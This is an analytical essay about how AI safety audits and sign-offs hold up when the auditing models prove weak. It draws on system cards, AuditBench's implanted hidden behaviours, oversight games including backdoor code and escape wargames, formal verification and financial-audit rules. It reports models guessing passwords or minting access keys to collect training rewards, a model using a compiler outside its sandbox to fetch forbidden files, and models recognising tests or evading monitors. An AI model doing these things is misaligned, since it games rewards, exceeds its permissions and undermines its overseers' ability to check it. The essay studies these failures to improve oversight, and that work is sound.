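Both cards compare the new model with older ones, but the July card doesn't say outright whether Anthropic audited the older models again. It probably did, because the captions give the same number of sessions for every model. Anthropic can't have just reused the July averages in September, because the list of scenarios had grown by about 500. The charts show all the models under one set-up at a time, so readers can't tell how much a model's score changes when only the investigator changes.

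Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 in both July and September, so the main ranking held after the investigators changed. This is some evidence that the July result didn't depend on the investigators. It isn't evidence that the judge was reliable, because Mythos 5 judged both audits and would have overlooked the same things each time. Mythos 5 was also grading itself. Judges tend to favour models that resemble them, but any such bias would have helped Mythos 5, which still ranked below Opus 5.

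Mythos 5.1 may be a worse judge of Claude's work. Anthropic found that it is the first model since Opus 4.7 to grade a conversation slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote it.

Other published results did change between the cards. In July, Sonnet 5 gave in to 0.93% of attempts to hijack it through hidden instructions on web pages, and in September to 0.28%. Anthropic had changed the test scenarios in between, so the difference doesn't show that Sonnet 5 had become safer. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for Anthropic, found a mistake in its own results for earlier cards, which didn't take a stronger auditor to find. It had labelled some runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" when, because of a changed default setting, the models had reasoned before they answered.

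Another correction came from an outside partner testing Fable 5.1. In one of thousands of trials, the model used a compiler outside its sandbox to fetch files it shouldn't have had. The partner then searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same test. Anthropic rates the incident as minor because neither model hid what it was doing or altered anything outside the test. If we accept that rating, the incident doesn't overturn the sign-off on Fable 5. Opus 5 took the test only after the partner had closed the hole, so its clean result doesn't show what it would have done with the hole open.

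Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders, not its own evaluations, caught this and other recent incidents. Its September card lists seven blind spots of the audit, including very long tasks, languages other than English, and work alongside other AI agents. Mythos 5 had already pointed out the blind spot about working with other agents when Anthropic asked it to review a draft of the July card. Opus 5's good score in July is therefore weak evidence about how it behaves in that setting.

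### Training tasks that weaker models had passed

The September card also describes an unusually clear case of weaker models wrongly signing off on tasks that Anthropic uses to train its models.

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Some of these tasks use a simulated desktop. Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, a manual review found that a few of the desktop tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password. The model could earn its reward by guessing common passwords, such as "admin123", or by creating new access keys to bypass the login.

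Anthropic then tested its models on other computer tasks that asked for a login. All its production models tried to get credentials every time, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more drastic in about 20% of attempts. Anthropic reviewed every environment (a task with its simulated computer) in this part of the training and found that about half rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. It has removed these from future training until it can repair them.

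Anthropic had checked new environments for such loopholes, but it says the checks failed for two reasons. The older, less capable models it used couldn't find some of the loopholes, and it hadn't re-audited the old environments after improving the process. The model in training exposed the problem, since it earned a reward for finding each loophole that the earlier auditors had missed.

If half of the approved environments had a problem, an approved environment was as likely to be faulty as sound. The checks may still have caught some faulty environments. By the formula for a clean report, an auditor that catches half of the faulty environments would leave this result if two-thirds of the candidates had been faulty to begin with. Model strength was also not the only limit. Anthropic has since found that weaker models can spot more of these loopholes if they get much more computing time and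 better harnesses and prompts.

The July card had already reported that an early version of Opus 5, accidentally logged out of a service during an evaluation, tried common passwords to get back in. Anthropic listed this among "very rare" behaviours in the traffic it monitors. Both findings can be right, because models nearly always guess when they face a login screen and have no password, but they seldom face one. A low rate across all traffic is therefore poor evidence of how models behave in situations that seldom arise in it.

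### Measuring a detection rate with implanted behaviours

Nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a real model, so Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the flaws themselves.

They trained copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. For each behaviour, some copies learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which displayed it, and others from 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaved this way. They then trained the copies not to confess, some with examples of evasive answers alone and others with penalties for confessing as well. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

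The investigator was always Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It had 16 tries at each model with each set of tools:

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
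| Chat and batches of user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of answers begun for the target | 51.6% |
| Chat and the results of a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering", which alters the target's internal activity | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the target write something other than a normal reply, which can reveal what the target has learned to hide. They helped only when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and ran them at once. When Haiku had to write each prompt itself, its success rate stayed at about 35%. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, Haiku never used the tool.

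Petri's results distracted the investigator. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and when the investigator read its summaries, it asked the target about a third as many questions as in chat-only runs. But Petri was good at exposing models that defer to mistaken users. The investigator identified them in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 with chat alone.

Looking inside the model sometimes helped too. One group of targets was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. Chat alone exposed this in 1 of 16 runs, and a tool that describes the target's internal activity in words raised that to 14. Two of the batch tools exposed it in 15 without looking inside the model.

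How the team trained the target mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and examples of evasive answers. On models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If a model has a 40% chance of a hidden behaviour, a clean report lowers that to 25% at the higher detection rate and 34% at the lower one, but auditors of a real model don't know which group it resembles.

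These rates may overstate how often an auditor would find natural flaws. Fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour often leaves traces in a small part of the model that researchers can recognise, but behaviour that emerges from general training may not. Haiku was also told that there was something to find, and it had ten guesses. Every target had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often Haiku would report one in a sound model. Natural flaws could be easier to find in one respect, because the team deliberately trained the targets to keep quiet, and a model with a natural flaw may not do so. The password guessing came to light without any confession, once someone gave the models a login screen.

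AuditBench compares tools, so it doesn't measure how much investigators differ in capability. A newer model might do much better than Haiku 4.5 with the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues have released the 56 models and their software, so an organisation could run its old and new auditors on the same targets and measure the gap directly.

### Targets that recognise a test

Code behaves the same whether or not somebody is auditing it, but a model may notice the audit and act differently. Anthropic looks for this by reading models' internal activity during its behavioural audit. A judge model then decides whether the target treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the shares of audit sessions in which it did:

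| Model | Share of sessions |
| --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in size or even in direction. The size could matter a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the sessions that it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 43% of tests at random, the audit will measure a rate of 5.7%, which is too low but still a warning. If it recognises 95% of the scenarios with the highest stakes, the audit will measure 0.5% there, and repeating the same scenarios won't help. The error could also go the other way, if a model takes liberties because it thinks nothing is real.

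Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 voiced this suspicion less often than earlier models, and Anthropic couldn't explain why. But when it analyzed the model's internal activity, it found unspoken awareness of being graded. A drop in voiced suspicion is therefore a poor reason to trust an audit more.

Anthropic also tests whether models can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 did better than every other model in some of these tests, and it had more control over its written reasoning than most earlier models. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 will be harder to monitor. Anthropic found little sign that the model deliberately underperforms in tests, so the concern is what it could do if it tried.

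### When the auditor is weaker than its target

Older models often have to audit the newest one. For example, Mythos 5 judged Mythos 5.1, and the still older Opus 4.8 screened Mythos 5.1's training for cheating.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how much such a disadvantage matters by treating oversight as a game. A Guard tries to catch a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H,

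P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard whose rating is 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, or 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game rather than general ability. In the model, a player needs some minimum general ability before its skill improves. Skill then rises linearly with general ability until the player has mastered the game, after which further ability makes no difference. The slope depends on the game and the role, so a gap of 400 points in general ability may produce a larger or smaller gap in skill at the game.

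The team had language models play four games against each other:

| Game | What the Guard does | Do more capable Houdinis play better? | Success of nested oversight at a 400-point gap in general ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | No | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Works out which player is the secret killer | Yes, but Guards gain more from ability | 13.5% |
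| Backdoor Code | Looks for hidden sabotage in a program | Yes, and they gain more than Guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping | No | 9.4% |

The percentages are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next, until the checks have covered all 400 points. Every check has to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply. Smaller steps make each check easier but create more chances to fail.

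Suppose skill rises point for point with general ability and the Guard's role has a built-in advantage of 300 points. A single check across the whole 400-point gap leaves the Guard 100 points behind, so it wins 36% of the time. If two checks split the gap equally, each Guard is 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time, so both succeed 41% of the time. With four equal steps, all the checks succeed 33% of the time. Without the built-in advantage, a single check would succeed 9% of the time, and two checks would both succeed 6% of the time.

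The 10% figure doesn't measure the chance that an audit catches a dangerous model. In Backdoor Code, the game most like an audit, a Houdini loses if its backdoor doesn't work, even when the Guard notices nothing. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker Houdinis. In Wargames, the models only described how they would escape, and another model decided whether they had succeeded. The Houdinis in all four games were also told to win, whereas a model under audit may not be trying to deceive anyone. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Chatbot Arena ratings, which partly reflect what people like in an answer.

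The games do support the more modest conclusion that the effect of a capability gap depends heavily on how people set up the oversight. Debate did well because a more capable judge did better, while a more capable debater gained nothing. An auditor that can rewind the conversation and control everything the target sees also has a large advantage, though the games don't measure how large.

### Which old sign-offs on models still matter

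A flaw in a model's old audit can do direct harm only while the model is still in use, but old models can stay in service where customers don't expect them. When Fable 5.1's safety filters block a request about hacking, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked requests about biology. Someone who chooses Fable 5.1 therefore also relies on the sign-offs for two older models.

In Anthropic's browser tests, attempts to hijack Fable 5.1 succeeded more often when an older model, Opus 4.8, took over. Attackers made 1,100 attempts with Fable 5.1's additional safeguards switched off, and 29 succeeded. Opus 4.8 took over in only 11% of the attempts, but those included 20 of the successes. About one in six attempts succeeded when it took over, compared with about one in 115 when no older model did. The attackers had developed their methods against Opus 4.7, which may have made Opus 4.8 look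 worse. With the safeguards on, no attack succeeded. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 had similarly low success rates.

An old model can also affect its successors through training. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on text that other models had generated. AuditBench shows that a model can pick up a behaviour this way, since half of its targets learned theirs from conversations in which a Claude model deliberately displayed it. Ordinary training text would presumably pass on much less. The faulty training environments are a more definite problem. Removing them improves future training but doesn't correct models that have already learned to guess passwords.

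Some release decisions rely on older ones. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported audit results for Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar, because the two share an underlying model. In July it rated the alignment risk from Opus 5 (roughly, the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions) as "very low". Part of its reasoning was that Fable 5 had already received that rating, that Opus 5 was no more capable overall, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies. If the Fable 5 rating was wrong, the Opus 5 rating would lose much of its support.

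By November the rating for the newest model, Mythos 5.2, was "low", and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. "Low" is a worse rating than "very low", but it applies to a more capable model, so it doesn't reverse Anthropic's July conclusion about Opus 5.

Models that have audited other models deserve particular attention. Mythos 5 judged Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and reviewed the drafts of both models' alignment assessments. If Mythos 5 turned out to systematically overlook a certain kind of deception, its verdicts on those two models would need checking, even if nobody had found fault with either model.

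## Evidence that stays valid whoever produced it

When an auditor turns out to be weak, anyone who relied on its judgement must reconsider, but parts of its audit may still be sound. If it reported a crash and attached the input that causes it, anyone can run the program on that input, and the result doesn't depend on how good the auditor was. The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence by how much a later reader has to take on trust, from most to least.

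| Evidence | What a later reader can verify alone | What the reader must take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare verdict | Only that the auditor gave it | Everything else |
| Reasoned report | Whether each argument holds and fits the code | That the arguments cover everything important |
| Log of the search | Which files the auditor opened, which tools it ran, when it stopped | That it would have recognised a flaw in front of it |
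| Tests that anyone can rerun | Whether the program passes them | That these tests would expose a serious flaw |
| Machine-checked proof | Whether the stated property follows from the stated assumptions | That the checker works, and that the property and assumptions are the right ones |

A reasoned report is better than a bare verdict mainly because a reader can find mistakes in its reasoning. Anyone who knows C could have objected to the May curl report's argument about buffer limits, without waiting for a newer model.

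A log of the files an auditor opened is most useful for lowering trust. A file the auditor never opened wasn't audited, but the auditor may also have missed something in the files it did open. The harness should write the log, because a model's own account of where it looked would itself have to be trusted.

Tests are much better, though it is easy to overrate them. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, had Claude Opus 4.8 fix 500 real software issues that come with hidden tests. Its patches passed all the tests on 85.0% of the issues. Another model then searched for inputs on which a passing patch behaved differently from the developers' own fix, and only 58.2% survived. Nearly a third of the patches that had passed every test therefore failed a new one. (Some may have differed only in ways that the issue left open.)

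### Finding a proof and checking it

The factorization 83 × 97 proves that 8,051 is not prime. The factors take some work to find, but anyone can check them with one multiplication, whether they came from a mathematician or a lucky guess. It is harder to show that a number is prime, because a report that someone looked for factors and found none is only as reliable as their search. Mathematicians solve this with primality certificates, short lists of numbers that let anyone confirm by routine calculation that a number is prime.

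A clean report is also a claim that something is absent, and a machine-checked proof works like the certificate:

1. Somebody writes a specification, a precise statement such as "for every input of up to 1,000 bytes, this program finishes without reading outside its own memory".
2. A prover, which can be a person or an AI, writes a proof in a formal language. Each step has to follow from the definitions and earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules.
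3. A small program called the kernel goes through the proof and accepts it only if every step follows the rules.

The second step is the difficult one, but only the other two need to be trusted. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A weak prover takes longer and gives up more often, but a proof the checker accepts is as good as one from the strongest prover. In the formula for a clean report, d is therefore 1 for violations of the specification, whatever the prover's record elsewhere.

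Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, one of the main proof languages, is an example. In the first attempts, the AI agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts still supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding boilerplate, and nobody had to trust those lines less because of the agents that wrote them.

If a prover finds no proof, its ability does matter. A weak prover will fail to verify many sound programs, so its failure is poor evidence of a flaw. The question stays open, and a stronger prover can try again later with the same specification.

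### What Anthropic proved about 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs about real software took experts years, so hardly any software had them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes work with the start-up Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

Anthropic started with OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds huge numbers of odd inputs to open-source software. Each library has one or more small test programs, called entry points, that pass the input to the library and fail if it crashes. Anthropic turned the expected outcome of these tests into specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each of 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without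 a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code by its programmers).

Fuzzing could not have tested every possible input under 64 MB, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proofs are about 180 million lines long, written in the language of the Rocq proof assistant. Nobody needs to read them all, because Rocq's kernel checked them.

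The claim holds within a model of a computer. The program runs on a RISC-V processor, in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and all its library code built into one file, and Linux behaves as the model assumes. These limits exclude quite a lot:

- A counter that overflows only after four gigabytes of input is outside the claim.
- So is any function that the entry points never call.
- A library can also give wrong answers without crashing. Curl's connection-reuse flaws needn't crash anything, so a proof like these could be perfectly valid for a program that has such a flaw.
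- Most servers and phones have x86 or Arm processors, and the same source code compiled for those is a different program.

When Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies only to the fixed code. Users of the older release get a bug report from the work, but no assurance.

None of this is a criticism of the proofs, and stronger properties can be proved too. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. But a relying party who hears only that a library is "formally verified" could easily believe far more than anybody proved. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to drop that phrase and name the properties instead.

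### How a proved assurance can still fail

A proof reduces how much people have to take on trust, though the size of the reduction varies. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the security of the messaging app Signal. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, or one for every 250 lines of proof. These lines state the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. A mistake in them can undermine the result, and the proof-checking kernel won't catch it.

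The specification is probably the weakest part when an AI writes it. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 an issue and the surrounding code and asked only for a specification, with a small program that provably met it. A panel of other models audited the specifications and passed 56% of them, averaged over three verification languages. The most common failure, in 42.5% of cases, was to leave out part of what the issue required, so that a program could satisfy the specification and still contain the bug. These specifications could still be right about the functions they did describe.

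The model's patches also improved little when it wrote and verified its own specification. They resolved at most 85.6% of issues, compared with 85.0% without any specification. When the researchers supplied a correct one, the average rose to 95.1%. If an auditor's sign-off is a proof against its own specification, somebody else therefore needs to read that specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar point about an Anthropic engineer who had Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits. This led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs, which are useful even if the specification was flawed, but it didn't show that the rest of the code is correct.

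A formal model can also misdescribe the real program, as in one documented case from SWE-Proof. For each task, SWE-Proof includes a formal version of the old, buggy code, which the verifier must reject, to check that the specification is strong enough to detect the bug. One task from the automation tool Ansible had passed in two of the specification languages. But the old and new code gave the same results when run on the same inputs, because the change affected only which internal function the code called. The verifier had correctly rejected the formal versions of the old code because they contained wrong values, but the real code never produces those values. Ma and colleagues withdrew the task's admission in both languages.

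Sometimes a mistake of this kind happens to do no damage. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, an error in the trusted part made a theorem weaker than the one in the company's paper, but Claude had proved the stronger version as an intermediate step. Succinct found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the trusted parts easier for people to read.

Assumptions about the environment can fail after the proof is finished. The Ethereum Foundation describes proofs about SP1, a system for proving that RISC-V programs ran correctly. These proofs depend on four explicit axioms, which are statements they use without proving. One axiom assumes that a channel between the simulated machine and its host is off, and another assumes that SP1's memory protection is off. The proofs don't cover a user who turns either on. False axioms are worse, because they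 can introduce a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction.

Proving things about the compiled program removes one large assumption, since nobody then has to trust the compiler (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Keles agrees but considers the remaining assumptions huge, because the descriptions of the processor and of Linux both need checking against the real thing. Such descriptions can at least be tested. Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it matches a formal description of Python's behaviour. To test that description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The roughly 850 differences all involved edge cases that the team already knew about.

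If the code changes, the proof still holds for the old version, but the new version has none, and the organisation has to notice this. That is easier than with other sign-offs, because the organisation can compare a fingerprint of the file it runs with the one in the proof, or run the checker to see whether the old proof is also valid for the new version.

The last possibility is that the checker accepts an invalid proof. How likely this is depends on the tool. For proofs in Lean, SWE-Proof relies on the kernel and three standard axioms of mathematics. For proofs in Nagini, which verifies Python, it relies on a translation into another language, a verification program, and an automatic solver for logical formulas. Kleppmann thinks it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a good checker. Keles reports that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether an AI has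 exploited a fault in the kernel.

There are also simpler ways to cheat, such as leaving a gap with a placeholder, adding a convenient axiom, or quietly proving an easier theorem. A file with these problems may still compile without errors. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and comparing the finished proof with them, using the tools SafeVerify and Comparator.

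A fault in a proof checker would at least be easy to recover from, because everyone can recheck their old proofs once somebody has repaired it. Rechecking the 2,233 verified specifications in SWE-Proof takes about eight and a half hours of computing. If a faulty auditor left only verdicts, without proofs, someone has to redo the audits.

### How SWE-Proof keeps its records

Most audits will not come with proofs, at least for now, so it matters how far good records can make up for that. SWE-Proof is a useful model because it faced a smaller version of this problem. It assembled about 3,000 bundles of specifications, proofs and tests in five weeks and kept changing the software that checked them, so a bundle that passed in July might not have passed under the August version.

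The team recorded 48,227 outcomes and linked each to the code that produced it, but only 39,786 of them (82%) are labeled with the version of the checking code. The records contain 625 such versions. When the team tightened a check, it could see which outcomes came from the old definition, and it derived 102 of them again. Without the labels, it would have had to either redo every outcome or trust them all.

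The team also never stores a bundle's "admitted" status. Its software works out the status from the recorded outcomes whenever somebody asks, so a bundle can't keep an approval that its current outcomes no longer support. If a check can't apply to a bundle, the record shows that and the reason, rather than a pass. The same rule would have prevented the mistake of logging a model's refusal as a clean report.

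The most useful habit is keeping failed attacks. To test a specification, an auditor model tries to write a program that is plainly wrong but that the specification still accepts. The verifier, not the auditor, determines whether the attack worked. If it fails, the auditor records the program and why it failed. A later auditor can rerun all the old attacks, which takes only computing time, and has to invent new ones only where the specification has changed.

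A saved record of failed attacks has the same limit as other tests. It shows that one attacker with a certain budget failed, and a better attacker might succeed. But the record lets the better attacker start where the old one stopped, and it lets anyone see how hard the old one tried.

Ma and colleagues also had a stronger model repeat part of the audit without seeing the original verdicts. They used specifications that models had written during the experiments, because audits found almost nothing wrong with the finished ones. The stronger model gave three independent verdicts on each specification. Its verdicts on whether a specification covered everything the issue required had a Fleiss κ of 0.861, where 1 is again perfect agreement.

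That figure measures how well the stronger model agreed with itself, not with the original auditor, so it doesn't show how many of the old verdicts were right. It also doesn't show that the stronger model was right, since a model with a blind spot can overlook the same problem three times. Finding out what the first auditor missed requires comparing the old and new verdicts on the same specifications.

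Better evidence for the new verdicts comes from the project's hidden tests, which are independent of the audit. The verdicts were strongly associated with whether the accompanying patch passed those tests, with an odds ratio of 13.5 (95% range about 8 to 23). If half of the patches succeeded when the specification failed the audit, that ratio would mean that 93% succeeded when it passed.

### The minimum an AI sign-off should record

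SWE-Proof's records run to hundreds of lines per bundle, which is more than most organisations will want for a routine code review. A much shorter record would be enough to answer most of the questions that come up when a stronger auditor becomes available. Someone has to make the record at the time of the audit, because providers retire models and developers overwrite files.

| Item | What to write down | What it allows later |
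| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact version | A fingerprint of the files or compiled program, or for a hosted model its name, settings and the date | Telling whether a flaw was already there, and whether the copy in use is the one audited |
| Model and harness | Model version, instructions, tools and the software around them | Finding the same auditor's other sign-offs and measuring its detection rate |
| Effort | Number of runs, computing budget, and why the search stopped | Comparing the old auditor with a new one on equal terms |
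| Scope | Parts examined, kinds of flaw sought, and assumptions made | Deciding whether a new finding contradicts the sign-off |
| Attempts | Tests, attacks and dismissed findings, in a form that others can rerun | Repeating the work cheaply and catching real flaws that a reviewer dismissed |
| Omissions | Unopened files, refusals, timeouts and checks that didn't apply | Auditing the gaps first |

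The detail people are most likely to leave out of their records is what an audit skipped, because software tends to hide it. For example, the Semgrep runs that scanned no files still ended with a success status. An organisation that had kept only the status would count them as clean reports and have no way to tell them from runs that did scan files.

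## How financial auditors withdraw and redo past opinions

Financial auditors have long had rules for what to do when a past opinion turns out to be wrong. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets these rules for the auditors of public companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the PCAOB. The SEC has also twice had to decide what to do about everything a single firm had signed, first with Arthur Andersen in 2002 and then with BF Borgers in 2024.

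### What an audit opinion promises

In a clean audit opinion, the auditor states that a company's accounts give a fair picture, in all material respects, of its finances at a certain date. An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The auditor offers reasonable assurance, meaning high confidence but not certainty, that the accounts contain no such error.

Auditors often use about 5% of profit as a starting point for deciding which errors are material. At a company with a profit of $100 million, an error of less than $5 million would usually be too small to matter unless it hid something like a bribe. If somebody later finds a $1 million mistake, the opinion still stands. If they find $20 million of invented sales, the opinion was wrong, but the audit may have been competent, because managers can forge documents and get friendly customers to confirm false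 invoices. An auditor can also skip half the work and approve accounts that happen to be correct.

The PCAOB has one standard for accounts that turn out to be wrong (AS 2905) and another for audits that turn out to be inadequate (AS 2901).

### When the accounts were wrong

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2905*, an auditor who has issued a report has no duty to keep checking the accounts. That changes if the auditor learns of something that would have called for investigation during the audit. The auditor then takes these steps:

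1. Find out, with the client's help, whether the information is reliable and whether the facts existed at the date of the report.
2. If so, ask whether the report would have been different, and whether anyone who still relies on the accounts would think the information important. The older the accounts are, the less likely this is.
3. If both answers are yes, advise the client to tell the people relying on the accounts. The client can issue corrected accounts, or include the correction in the next accounts if they are about to come out. If working out the correction would take a long investigation, the client announces in the meantime that nobody should rely on the old accounts.
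4. Check that the client has done this. If the client refuses, warn every member of the board, then notify the client, the regulators and everyone known to be relying on the report that it is no longer reliable.

These steps are similar to the four tests for an overturned sign-off, but AS 2905 also requires the auditor to consider whether anyone still relies on the report. An error in accounts that investors no longer use may require no action.

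The standard also covers cases where the client won't cooperate and the auditor may be unable to confirm the new information. The auditor can still announce that information has come up, that the client has not helped to check it, and that nobody should rely on the report if the information is true. The auditor may do this only if the accounts are likely to be misleading. When the auditor has confirmed the facts, the notice should be precise and avoid comments on anyone's motives.

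Auditors don't know most shareholders' names, so in practice a regulator often has to pass on news of a withdrawn opinion. Investors usually get it from Item 4.02 of Form 8-K, the form US companies use to report important events. A company must file the notice within four business days of concluding that people should stop relying on earlier accounts because of an error. The same deadline applies if its auditor tells it to take action to prevent reliance on an earlier audit report.

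Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing, and ISA 560 is much the same. After the company has issued its accounts, the auditor has no duty to look further, but must discuss any newly discovered fact that might have changed the report. If management corrects the accounts, the auditor checks the correction and issues a new report that points it out. If management does nothing, the auditor warns the board and then tries to stop people from relying on the old report.

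### When the audit was inadequate

The US rule for inadequate audits changes on 15 December 2026. The outgoing version of the PCAOB's *AS 2901*, which dates from 1983, applies when auditors discover that they left out a procedure "considered necessary at the time" but nothing suggests that the accounts are wrong. They first check whether other work, such as a later audit, may make up for the omission. If it doesn't, and people probably still rely on the report, the auditors carry out the missing procedure or a suitable substitute. They have no general duty to review old audits for omissions.

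The new version of the PCAOB's *AS 2901* applies to any "engagement deficiency", which roughly means a failure to follow the rules that applied to the audit. An auditor who had too little evidence for the opinion must either get the missing evidence or follow the AS 2905 steps to stop people from relying on the report. Under the old rule, auditors act if they believe that somebody is relying on the report or is likely to, whereas under the new one they act unless it is probable that nobody is. A report's inclusion in the company's latest required filing normally counts as evidence of reliance.

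The new AS 2901 takes effect together with QC 1000, a standard on how audit firms monitor and correct their own work. The PCAOB had postponed both. The SEC approved the final changes to QC 1000 on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). According to the PCAOB, one of those changes cuts how long firms must keep records of their quality-control systems from seven years to five.

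Neither version of AS 2901 requires auditors to reopen an old audit because a better technique has come along. Suppose a firm tested a sample of 60 invoices in 2023, which was normal practice, and by 2026 an AI tool could read all 100,000. The 2023 audit followed the rules of its time, so it has no deficiency. The firm doesn't have to run the new tool on the old invoices. But if it does and finds that thousands are fake, it has new information about facts that existed in 2023, so AS 2905 applies and the firm can't ignore what it found.

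That gives a firm a reason not to look for flaws in its past opinions, but an organisation that owns its old AI sign-offs has a reason to look, at least where the flaws would harm it.

### When a new auditor takes over

The PCAOB's *AS 2610* governs communication between a company's old auditor and its new one. Before accepting the job, the new auditor asks the old one about management's honesty, any disagreements or fraud, and the reasons for the change. The new auditor also asks to see the old one's working papers, which record the audit work and its findings.

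In an ordinary audit of the current year, the new auditor can use the previous auditor's working papers as part of the evidence that the opening figures are right. In a reaudit, where the new auditor gives a fresh opinion on already audited accounts, the papers can help with planning but are not enough to support the opinion. The new auditor is solely responsible for that opinion. If the necessary evidence is no longer available, the new auditor must qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

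Some evidence disappears, such as the goods that were in a warehouse two years ago. The new auditor can instead count the goods there today and work backwards. If there are 1,200 machines now, and the company has bought 500 and sold 300 since the date in question, it should have had 1,000 then. This figure is only as reliable as the records of purchases and sales, so the auditor has to test those too. Software is easier to check again, provided somebody kept the exact version that the old auditor examined.

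A new auditor who suspects that the old accounts were wrong asks the client to tell the previous auditor, and the three of them try to resolve the matter. The previous auditor may then have to follow AS 2905, even though it no longer audits the client. If the client refuses to tell the previous auditor, the new auditor considers resigning.

One custom in this process would be a bad model for AI auditing. The PCAOB provides a sample letter in which the new auditor promises not to comment on whether the old audit met the required standards, in exchange for wider access to the working papers. The letter is optional, and it protects the old auditor from having its own papers used against it in a lawsuit. But if every new auditor agreed to it, nobody would learn from these reviews which auditors miss the most.

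The international standard ISA 510 covers the opening figures in an auditor's first audit of a client. The new auditor needs enough evidence that these figures contain no error that would materially affect the current year's accounts. The auditor can get this evidence by reviewing the previous auditor's papers, testing the figures directly, or drawing on the current year's work, so the standard doesn't require repeating the whole previous audit.

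### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and audited roughly 2,300 US public companies. In March 2002 federal prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents about its client Enron. The charge did not allege that Andersen's audits of its other clients were bad.

The SEC (2002) let Andersen's old opinions stand. Its emergency measures, released on 18 March, did not apply to any report that Andersen had signed on or before 14 March. Andersen could also keep signing new reports, but under the SEC's *Requirements for Arthur Andersen LLP Auditing Clients* (2002), a company with a new report had to file a letter stating that Andersen had vouched for its own quality controls, the continuity of its staff, and access to its national office and foreign affiliates. The SEC's staff guidance, *Application of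 Requirements for Arthur Andersen Auditing Clients* (2002), exempted prior-year audits from the letter.

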